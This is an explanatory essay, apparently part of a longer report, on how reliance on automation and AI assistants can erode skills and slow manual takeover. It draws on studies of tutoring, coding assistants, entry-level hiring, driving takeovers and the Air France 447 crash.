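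Low stakes make giving up easier. A participant who skips a fraction problem loses nothing, whereas Ruth could lose the reactor, so she is unlikely to give up. A milder form of the effect could still matter in her work, because a tired operator may accept the first plausible diagnosis if looking for a second has come to feel unreasonably slow.

### Why hints seemed to do less harm

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant. Of these, 61% had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% had not used it. After the AI was removed, the people who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the group that never had AI.

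People might lose a skill if they ask a machine for answers, because they no longer practise it. Someone who asks only how to start dividing fractions still has to do the division, so she practises most of the task and gets used to finishing it.

But participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant. Those who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the group without AI, although both had done all the work by hand. The two groups must have differed in some other way, perhaps in ability or determination, that the three easy questions at the start didn't reveal. People who ask for hints may also be more determined than people who ask for answers, so the comparison can't show that an assistant limited to hints would protect anyone's skill. To find out, researchers would have to randomly give some people an assistant that refuses to provide answers.

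### Worry is not a measure of loss

Scientific American cites a 2026 survey of American health-care workers in which 70% of nurses and 77% of physicians were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The survey measures how common this worry is, but it can't show whether any of them has become worse at the job. A nurse may worry simply because she has read about the Polish study.

People's reports about their own thinking have a similar weakness. Margondai and colleagues describe a survey by Lee and colleagues (2025) of 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically when they used it. Their reports may be accurate, but a person who thinks less about a routine email can still be able to think hard about something else.

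People can also fail to notice that they have lost a skill, as Gillen's pilots did. An operator who hasn't taken over for a year has had no recent failures that could correct her opinion of her own skill. If a company relies on operators to ask for training, those who need it most might therefore be the least likely to ask.

### Whether practice brings the skill back

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by timing himself as he memorised lists of syllables, forgot them and memorised them again. An operator who performs badly after a long gap in practice may therefore need much less training than a beginner who performs just as badly.

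How much ability people lose depends on the skill, and a quick refresher may not restore it. Tatel cites military research in which simple refresher exercises often failed to restore the knowledge soldiers needed for tasks such as operating a missile launcher in a tank.

The studies of pilots give some indirect reason to think lost skill can be regained. If hand-flying depends more on practice in the past few weeks than on experience over a whole career, a few weeks of practice ought to improve a rusty pilot. But the researchers compared pilots with different amounts of recent practice. They didn't give the rusty ones extra flying and test them again, which would be much stronger evidence.

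Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might have disappeared within hours. They warn that it could also build up over months of daily use, but a 15-minute experiment can't show which happens. If the effect comes mainly from a changed expectation of effort, a short period of unaided work might reverse it. Missed practice takes longer to make up, because people have to do the work they skipped.

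How quickly people regain skills also affects the economic argument for letting skills decline. In Caosun and Aral's model, a worker regains skill at the same rate as she loses it. If experienced people regain it much faster, a firm could let skills fade and rebuild them cheaply when it needed them, as the US Navy did with celestial navigation.

Rebuilding lost skills works only if the firm has time to do it. Research on skill decay can make this easy to overlook, because people may start relearning during the test. Suppose Ruth attempts the same simulated failure four times and scores 40, 70, 85 and 95. Her average of 72.5 looks respectable, and her last score suggests that she has recovered her skill, but in a real failure she would get only the first attempt. *Procedural skill retention and decay* recommends that researchers separate what people have retained from what they relearn during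 testing. A plant that tests its operators should do the same by recording each operator's first score.

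## Whether newcomers still acquire the skills

A refresher can only restore a skill that someone once had, and Bainbridge doubted that the operators who succeeded the first, manually trained generation would have that skill. Suppose Ruth retires and her replacement, Daniel, joins a plant that already has the adaptive controller. At two interventions a year, he would need 200 years to match the 400 that Ruth made in one year with the fixed rules.

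Medical educators call this never-skilling. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from skill decay and from mis-skilling, in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that passes for the real one. It cites a study in which misleading AI explanations made medical students' diagnoses less accurate than no explanation did, and the students' confidence no longer matched whether they were right. Beginners judge themselves badly even without AI. In another study it cites, at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated their performance with simulated patients. Daniel may therefore be unable to tell what he has failed to learn.

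### Learning to program with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using an AI assistant hinders learning something new. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used the Python programming language every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio, and a randomly chosen group could use an assistant that would produce the correct code on request. All the participants then took a quiz without AI.

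The group with AI scored 50% on average, and the group without it scored 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, which programmers have to do when an AI's code fails. Anthropic, which ran the study, reports that the AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in that group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

People who worked without AI made more mistakes, including mistakes about the concepts in the quiz, and had to fix them alone. Anthropic suspects this is how they learned to debug. If so, a tool that prevents beginners' errors also removes some of their chances to learn. The adaptive controller does the same to Daniel when it corrects a drifting temperature before he sees it.

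The average hides large differences between people who used the assistant in different ways:

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Minutes taken | Quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
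| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked follow-up questions | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no AI. People who learned less didn't always work faster, since the slowest group also had the lowest score. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between hints and answers in the experiments by Liu and colleagues.

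### A tutor that withholds the answer

Bastani and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by deciding which tool each student would get. According to Knowledge at Wharton, their experiment involved nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had only traditional resources such as textbooks.

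Live in the Future reports that during practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the group without AI, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. The researchers then gave all the students an exam without the tools. Students who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while those who had used GPT Tutor scored about the same as that group.

Live in the Future describes the guarded tutor's effect on learning as positive, but students who used it scored about the same on the exam as students who had no AI. The tutor more than doubled their practice results, with no measurable benefit once they worked alone. An employer who judges trainees by what they produce with AI could therefore rate both AI groups above the group without it, even though neither was better at working alone.

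Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer, and PsyPost reports that the program got it right only 51% of the time. Copying wrong answers may explain some of the harm. Better models make fewer mistakes, but that makes copying more tempting. The programmers learned less even though their assistant could always supply correct code.

### Beginners who learned from the machine

Newcomers who improve with AI can also keep the improvement when it is unavailable. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an assistant that suggested replies to customers. Less experienced agents improved most, while quality slipped slightly among the most skilled, as Singh and colleagues note. This result shows only that the tool helped while it was running, which was also true of GPT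 Base. But during software outages, agents who had been using the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced. The outages were rare, so this finding rests on much less data than the main result.

The agents' situation differed from the Turkish students' in ways that probably matter. An agent had to decide whether a suggestion suited the customer, and the customer's next message showed whether it had worked. A student who copied an answer got no such feedback before the exam. The suggestions also reflected how the company's best agents handled similar problems, so a beginner saw good examples all day.

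Beginners still seem to learn when they make the decisions themselves and see the results. Daniel's controller lets him do neither, unless he tries to predict its actions, as Ruth could on a quiet night.

### From a quiz to a career

Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz minutes after the task, so it measured what people understood at that point. Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't establish whether the difference lasts. The engineers who coded by hand may have forgotten much of Trio within a month, and those who used AI may have learned it the next time something broke.

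Whether the gap lasts depends on how often they work unaided. Suppose it starts at 17 points and each unaided job halves it. After three jobs it would be about 2 points, too small to notice over a 40-year career. If the assistant writes the code every time, the gap stays at 17 points, and it may grow if later topics build on the one they missed. A quiz can't show which of these will happen, but the workplace experiment that Caosun and Aral proposed could, if it followed new recruits for several years and tested them on unfamiliar faults.

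Interviews give some idea of the longer-term effects, though they record impressions rather than measurements. Most of the junior developers in *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. One called what AI teaches "much more forgettable" than what you learn by making a mistake and looking up the solution.

The interviews are more informative about whom juniors ask for help. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors had turned to AI instead of senior colleagues to ask how to write something or which library to use. They still asked senior colleagues about business rules, a project's conventions and its overall structure. This may be a better use of seniors' time, but it also means fewer conversations. A senior who comes over to answer a trivial question may notice a serious problem that the junior didn't know to ask about.

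### Fewer places beside the best experts

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, builds an economic model around this kind of contact. People in the model start as novices and later become experts. Part of an expert's skill is tacit, so she can't write it down and a novice can acquire it only by working alongside her. A novice who does becomes as skilled as she is. Each expert who runs a project hires several novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do.

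Suppose there are 12 novices, each of whom will reach the skill level of the expert they work with, and the four best experts have skills of 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each project needs one expert and four novices, so the best three experts hire all the novices, and the next generation's average skill is 8. Machines then take over a quarter of the novices' work, so each project needs only three novices and the fourth expert can run a project too. Output rises and no novice is out of work, but three novices now learn from the expert with a skill of 4, and the next generation's average falls to 7.

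Ide's central result is that better automation of entry-level work raises output when firms adopt it but can slow later growth. This can happen even if just as many novices have jobs and all of them get hands-on practice, because they learn from worse teachers.

In the example, the damage is temporary because everyone eventually catches up with the best expert. Ide gets a lasting effect by assuming that a few experts are always far ahead of the rest, so the others always have more to learn. That assumption may fit surgery or software design better than running a reactor, where how well anyone can set a valve probably has a limit.

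The effect can also go the other way. If machines save so much supervision that each expert can run two projects with three novices each, the best two experts hire all 12, and the next generation averages 9. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the bad case better. He concedes there is little direct evidence that technology changes whom people learn from. However, studies of recessions and of hiring by large firms suggest that a first job can affect skills and earnings for years.

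Earlier models, including the one that produced the augmentation trap, examined whether a firm would maintain its employees' skills. Ide explains why the market may undersupply skill even when everyone is patient and well informed. If firms won't pay for portable skills, as Becker argued, trainees can pay for them by accepting lower wages. But working for the best experts is worth more to novices than the wages they can give up, and they can't borrow the difference because a lender can't repossess what they learn. They can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable. An expert deciding whether to replace a novice with a machine therefore has no reason to consider the full value of what the novice would have gained.

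Keeping its own operators in practice may therefore not be enough for Daniel's employer. The experienced people it hopes to hire in 2040 are now working in other companies' control rooms, where they may or may not be learning these skills.

### Knowledge collapse

Ide's experts pass on their knowledge in person, whereas *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies knowledge that anyone can use. In its model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how deposits affect cooling, and knowledge of the particular case, such as what is wrong with this reactor tonight. Each kind of knowledge makes the other more valuable.

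People can learn things that are useful to others while solving their own problems. When Ruth investigates why a reactor is warm, she may discover something that other plants can use, although she isn't paid for the discovery. If an AI agent tells her what tonight's fault is, she no longer has a reason to investigate, and the other plants never get what she would have found.

A simplified version shows how this could end in collapse. Let K be an industry's stock of general knowledge, which starts at 100. A fifth of it goes out of date each year, and people replace those 20 units if everyone investigates. Each person counts the effort of investigating as a loss of 30 and its benefit to her as K × (1 − a), where a is the share of her own problem that AI already solves.

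| Share AI solves (a) | Value of investigating when K is 100 | Investigation stops if K is below |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 30 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 60% | 40 | 75 |
| 75% | 25 | 120 |

When AI solves 50% of each person's problem, people keep investigating and the stock of knowledge stays at 100. If a shock pushed the stock below 60, people would stop investigating and it would eventually fall to zero. Better AI raises that threshold. Once AI solves more than 70% of each person's problem, investigating isn't worthwhile even with a full stock, so everyone stops and half the stock is gone in about three years.

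The full model has the same features. Acemoglu and colleagues find that more accurate AI helps each person at first, but that beyond some accuracy the loss of shared knowledge can outweigh the help. This can happen without anyone being short-sighted or mistaken, because the harm comes from all firms making a choice that is sensible for each of them given what everyone knows. In the model, better ways of pooling what people discover always help.

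Collapse comes easily in the simplified version because effort is all or nothing. If a quarter of the people would investigate anyway, out of curiosity or professional pride, they would add 5 units a year and the stock would settle at 25. Acemoglu and colleagues' argument also depends on effort responding strongly to incentives, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects that they never measure how strongly it does. It also argues that it is increasingly hard to believe AI can't create general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues partly anticipated this with an extension in which AI generates new data without human effort. Some general knowledge then survives the collapse, but their warning still holds unless such data can fully replace what people find out.

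In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Hollis Robbins points out that the model has identical cohorts and no overlap between old and young, and argues that including an older generation would change how stable the system is. Retired operators who remember how the valves behave could preserve knowledge. But in Ide's model the generations do overlap, and older people's knowledge still spreads only to those who work beside them.

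Research cited by Acemoglu and colleagues shows early signs of the mechanism. It found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and less reading and writing on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. Some of the missing questions were probably repeats that would have added nothing, so the fall in activity overstates the loss of knowledge.

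The model implies a drastic policy, which the MIT Stone Center summarises as a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on their accuracy. *Cognitive Commons* calls deliberately imprecise AI politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions, and recommends investing instead in institutions that collect and check human knowledge. Such investment seems safer, since it would help even if the collapse never came.

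### New skills for old

People who are less pessimistic reply that newcomers have always learned different skills from their elders and were usually better off for it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, note that the spread of information technology led to strong growth in jobs and real wages once firms and workers had adjusted, although some gained more than others. They expect the strongest benefits of AI for workers to come from products and tasks that don't exist yet, which measures based on today's tasks mostly miss. Ide's model supports this reply, because in it a technology that creates new work for novices leads the best experts to hire more of them, which spreads skill faster.

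The reply is persuasive about careers and wages but weaker about manual takeover, where the new skill has to be useful when the machine fails. Anthropic expects the details of programming syntax to matter less as AI writes more code. But it counts debugging among the skills people need to oversee AI, and debugging was where the learners with AI did worst. Daniel may become very good at reading the controller's history, a skill Ruth never needed in her early years. That could help him catch a worn valve weeks before she would have, but it won't teach him how far to open the valve by hand.

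An important question is whether people can supervise work they have never done. The fair test of Bainbridge's claim compares supervisors with manual workers, and it would answer this question if the supervisors were recruits who had never run the process by hand.

### The dispute over entry-level jobs

Newcomers miss out on learning on the job if employers don't hire them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues track employment using records from the American payroll company ADP, which cover between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month up to June 2026. They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed two fifths of occupations fell by about 11% after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while employment in the other three fifths grew by about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore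 about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 is 0.81). There is no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses overall.

Most of the change comes from reduced hiring. Young people in jobs exposed to AI haven't become more likely to leave or lose them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge taught in courses and complements the tacit knowledge gained through experience. If so, AI does the work that beginners could already do when they arrived, which used to make them worth employing while they learned the rest.

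They don't claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The table gives the gap in employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25 between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, adjusted for other differences between occupations.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 |
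| Share of graduates | −9.1 |
| All of these | −8.0 |

Allowing for education halves the gap, and the last figure could be due to chance. The smaller gap is hard to interpret because graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may be affecting them because it does what their courses taught them to do, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

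The gap between 2022 and 2024 is also much smaller in a national survey, at 2.2 points (indistinguishable from zero) compared with 13.2 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample leans towards large firms, and they worry that some of the missing young workers may have found jobs at firms outside it. If those firms have weaker mentors, as in Ide's model, these workers would have jobs but would learn less.

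Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the decline in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Fortune (2026) reports that the share of new hires going to juniors has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. Occupations exposed to AI are largely the ones that people can do from home, so either factor alone seems to explain the decline. When Lambert and Schindler estimated both effects together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

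Remote work is a plausible explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Beginners need more supervision and learn by watching colleagues (The Irish Times, 2026), and both are harder at a distance. The timing also supports this explanation, since junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, according to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*.

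Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll records as closely as they could, and found that exposure to AI still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The two studies therefore seem to disagree because their data differ. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and classified people by the seniority of their role, whereas the payroll study used age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and had returned to roughly their earlier relative position by late 2022. They have since fallen about 17 points below it, and were still falling in 2026. A one-off correction after the boom should have ended by then, but a lasting shift to remote work could still be contributing to the decline.

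The two causes may also have worked together. Forked Lightning argues that remote work split junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made them easier to hand to a machine. A firm that already sends juniors written instructions and gets files back may find it easy to send the same instructions to an AI.

The two explanations have similar implications for the supply of skilled people, since in both cases fewer beginners work near someone who knows the job, but the remedies differ. Firms that bring their juniors back to the office while using as much AI as before would help test the explanations. If remote work is the main cause, those firms would be expected to start hiring beginners again.

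## Whether people can take over in time

Daniel may learn to run the reactor by hand and still be too slow to save it. A takeover has five steps. The operator notices that something is wrong, understands what has happened, decides what to do, acts, and then brings the process back under steady control. All five steps must fit into the time before serious harm occurs, which driving researchers call the time budget.

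How the takeover time is spent depends on the process. Daniel can reach the valve control in seconds, but he may need several minutes to work out why the reactor is warming and several more to see whether his correction has worked, because the reactor responds with a delay. A driver has only seconds in total, so moving her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals takes up a noticeable share of them.

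People don't always take the steps in order. A driver may brake before she knows what is in front of her, which is usually sensible because it gives her more time. With other machines, acting before understanding the situation can make it worse.

### Slow decisions after an aid fails

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied the steps between noticing and acting. People made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from specialists. Versions of the system differed in how much of the decision they left to the person. The system then failed, and people had to decide alone.

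People who had used the more automated versions generally did worse after the failure than people who had kept part of the decision for themselves. They took longer to decide, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. Neither group had another task to distract them, so competing work can't explain the difference.

Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Someone who watches a machine choose a route can read the information without working out what each piece means for the choice, which they would have to do if they were choosing the route themselves. Skill decay is a less likely explanation, because skills have little time to fade during a laboratory experiment.

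### Seconds and metres on the road

Researchers have timed takeovers most often in driving. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, almost all of them done in simulators. Takeover time ran from a warning or a visible hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

The averages varied enormously. In one study, people braked 0.87 seconds after a bright red stop sign appeared. In another, they took 19.8 seconds to respond to a 60-second countdown. An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found a mean of 2.96 seconds across 87 results. At 120 km/h, a car covers 33.3 metres every second:

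| Takeover time | Where the figure comes from | Distance at 120 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.87 seconds | Braking for a stop sign | 29 metres |
| 2.96 seconds | Mean in the earlier review | 99 metres |
| 5 seconds | Illustration | 167 metres |
| 10 seconds | Budget that one review considered adequate | 333 metres |
| 19.8 seconds | Response to a 60-second countdown | 660 metres |

Drivers who took a long time to take over may have been able to act sooner. In Eriksson and Stanton's review, drivers given three seconds to take over did so after 1.14 seconds on average, while those given seven seconds took 3.04. People seem to use some of the extra time when they have it. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers distinguish a driver's ability to take over from the motivation to do so.

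Their analysis compared conditions within and between studies, then combined both kinds of comparison in one statistical model. In all three approaches, drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or when they could hear or feel the warning. They were slower when holding a device or doing something else that required looking away from the road. They were faster if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, so a driver whose car hands over control for the first time in a year may be slower than the reported averages. Age had no consistent effect.

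An average also doesn't show how long the slowest people take, and they matter most for safety. In slides titled *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) note that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times. Suppose drivers take three seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and their times follow a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. About one driver in 50 would then need more than seven seconds. A seven-second warning would be more than twice the average takeover time but still too short for that driver.

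Martens and Zhang also point out that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well. A driver who jerks the wheel after one second has a short takeover time but may leave her lane. Another review by Radlmayr and Bengler, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that people with longer time budgets took over later but did it better.

Drivers therefore need at least as long to drive well again as they do to touch the controls. If a driver brakes after three seconds but needs another 15 to hold a steady course, she has travelled 100 metres before acting and 600 before stabilising the car. The time to stabilise is harder to establish because researchers don't share a standard measure of good driving after a takeover. The 0.2 seconds of warning in the Tempe crash was far too short to act or to stabilise the car.

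### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic and killed all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The automation followed fixed rules and did not learn from data, but the takeover involved all five steps.

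The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes earlier, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed.

| Time | Aircraft and automation | Crew |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control | The copilot on the right takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
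| 2:10:16 | Airspeed readings are wrong | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand speed display is correct again | The copilot on the left has noticed the climb and asked his colleague to descend |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | The copilot on the right selects full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 2:11:42 | The aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and the warning soon stops | The captain returns |
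| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea | No one has identified the stall |

In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift. The basic remedy is to lower the nose. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from raising the nose too far, but they had lost reliable airspeed data and switched to a mode without that protection.

The crew noticed the disconnection at once and took manual control within seconds. About ten seconds later, they identified the loss of airspeed, but they never connected it with the procedure for unreliable speed readings. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning. The copilot on the right had acted before he understood the problem and created a more dangerous one. No speed display was wrong for more than 61 seconds, but the aircraft was stalling by the time the last one recovered.

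Some of the failure was in manual skill. BEA describes the first nose-up movements as abrupt, excessive and unsuitable for high-altitude flight. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude, so this looks more like a skill they had never acquired than one they had lost. An internal Air France review had also found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills, which fits the later comparison of short-haul and long-haul fleets. But that finding can't show whether these two pilots' skills had declined.

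The crew also misunderstood the situation. The copilot on the right reduced the thrust at one point and later tried to extend the speedbrakes, so he may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He may also have believed this aircraft could not stall. BEA inferred these explanations from his words and actions, since he never said what he was trying to do.

The displays made the problem harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed but displayed no message about it. The crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. Guidance bars on the main display disappeared and came back, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began.

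The stall warning then became misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the wing-angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning. Lowering the nose could make the readings valid again and restart the warning, while raising the nose could stop it. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that he should raise the nose, when he needed to lower it.

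Training had prepared the crew for an easier version of the failure. They had practised unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous year, but without the stream of messages they faced that night. They had practised stalls at about 10,000 feet, knowing the stall was coming. Neither kind of exercise included the surprise that BEA thought had contributed to the first violent movements of the controls.

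Other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also found the stall warning surprising or irrelevant, and none of those in BEA's study had used the emergency manoeuvre. But in the known incidents the aircraft had not strayed far from the intended path, which suggests a crew could survive some confusion if it kept the aircraft steady. On flight 447, the climb used up the time in which the copilots might have worked out what was wrong.

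The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection. He had flown nearly 11,000 hours, but he had not seen the climb, and his colleagues told him that they had lost control and "tried everything". BEA concluded that by about 2:12 only a very determined crew that fully understood the situation might have recovered the aircraft.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

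One accident can't show whether more automation generally leaves people less able to cope when a machine fails. In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They counted a machine as more automated if it did more of one stage of a task or took over a later stage. In a hospital, for example, the stages might be drawing attention to a symptom, suggesting a diagnosis, recommending a treatment and giving the drug.

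More automation generally improved performance while the machine worked and worsened it after the machine failed. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues compare this result to trees, which fall harder the taller they are.

Onnasch and colleagues expressed the pattern as a rank correlation, which is 1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after a breakdown, across nine. Of those nine experiments, five found that performance got worse with more automation, three found almost no relationship and one found that it improved.

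These figures show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. The method ranked the conditions in each experiment and ignored the size of the differences, so a half-second delay could count as much as a crash.

The harm seemed greatest when the machine went beyond analysing information and chose an action. Among experiments that compared designs with and without this step, the correlation for manual performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, since people who no longer choose have less reason to work out what the information means. But only two of the experiments seem to have contributed to the figure, so the finding is promising but too tentative to use as a design rule.

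Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among crews of expert operators, who carried out realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. A computerised aid helped the crews run test procedures on the pressure relief system. The crews worked either manually or with one of three degrees of automation.

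A valve failed to close during the exercise. Jamieson and Skraaning found no sign that crews with more automation handled the failure worse, and situation awareness, as they measured it, improved. They concluded that the trade-off was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment hadn't tested the trade-off properly. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the aid kept working. Similarly, more help from Ruth's controller might well improve her response to a broken pump, but she could still not know what to do if the controller itself failed.

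They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not whether they knew the current values. Ruth could know that the position of the coolant valve matters without knowing that it is fully open.

In their own ratings, operators did complain more about being out of the loop as automation increased, as predicted. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings too little weight. The ratings are some evidence, but they can't outweigh a good measure of performance, because the 37 studies in Endsley's later work on AI showed that people are poor judges of their own awareness.

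The study may also have been too small, with eight crews in each condition. If more automation worsened performance by half a standard deviation, and eight crews each worked under both conditions, an ordinary statistical test would detect the difference less than a quarter of the time. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that none existed. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the claimed trade-off.

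In a 2018 exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning gave a broader reason for doubting the laboratory results. They argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree, so researchers can't reliably predict control-room performance from simpler tasks. They preferred to study realistic settings and draw design principles from the findings.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as a failure of automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad, and used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. A presentation on the 2014 results for the US National Academies used a broad definition, which included cases where a machine surprises its operator because she misunderstands how it works.

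Flight 447 shows why a narrow definition is awkward. The autopilot disconnected as designed when the probes failed, but the pilots still lost its help. In the nuclear experiment, the equipment failed but the participants still had help. For someone who has to take over, whether the help remains matters more than which component broke.

The participants also differed. Most of the 18 experiments used students who had only just learned the task, and only three used experts. Nuclear operators have years of knowledge to draw on and colleagues who may notice what they miss. Either could protect them when the automation fails, but in the nuclear experiment the aid was still working, which could also have protected them. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

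Neither set of results provides much evidence about skills that have gone unused for years. The students' skills were new, and the nuclear operators were well-trained professionals. A plant manager who is reassured by the nuclear study is assuming that her own operators are equally well prepared. The fair test of Bainbridge's claim, with people who have supervised a machine for years, would fill this gap if the aid itself failed during the test. It would need enough crews to detect a moderate difference, and it would also have to measure their routine work.

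### When information is enough

An operator who doesn't know what has been happening needs information, while one who can't control the process needs practice. The difference affects how much time each remedy can save. These invented figures give the minutes that Ruth needs after her adaptive controller fails:

| Step | With neither | With a clear summary of events | With recent practice | With both |
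| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understand | 5 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Decide | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stabilise | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 13.5 | 9.5 | 8 | 5 |

The summary saves time because Ruth no longer has to reconstruct the past few hours, but it doesn't help her steady the reactor. If she has ten minutes, either remedy is enough. If she has six, she needs both, and if she has three, the plant can't rely on her to take over.

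Some failures don't fit neatly into either category, because an operator may know a procedure but fail to recognise that it applies. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) classify failures using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between practised skills, familiar rules and reasoning from knowledge. The crew of flight 447 had trouble with all three. They handled the aircraft badly, didn't apply the airspeed procedure and never worked out that they had stalled.

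A message that the airspeed readings were unreliable might have reminded the crew of the procedure, which they had practised within the past year. A clear display of the wing's angle to the air might have helped them recognise the stall while they could still recover. But the copilot on the right began pulling the nose up almost as soon as the autopilot disconnected, before he could have read and understood an explanation, so in those first seconds he had to rely on what he had already practised.

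## The case that practice and design can keep people capable

People who think operators can stay capable argue that operators lose skill because of how work is divided between them and the machine, not because the machine is good, and that this division can change. They point to cases like Air France flight 447. The copilot who pulled up the plane's nose had never trained to fly by hand at high altitude. His airline could have given him that training, and Airbus could have designed a message telling him that the speed readings disagreed.

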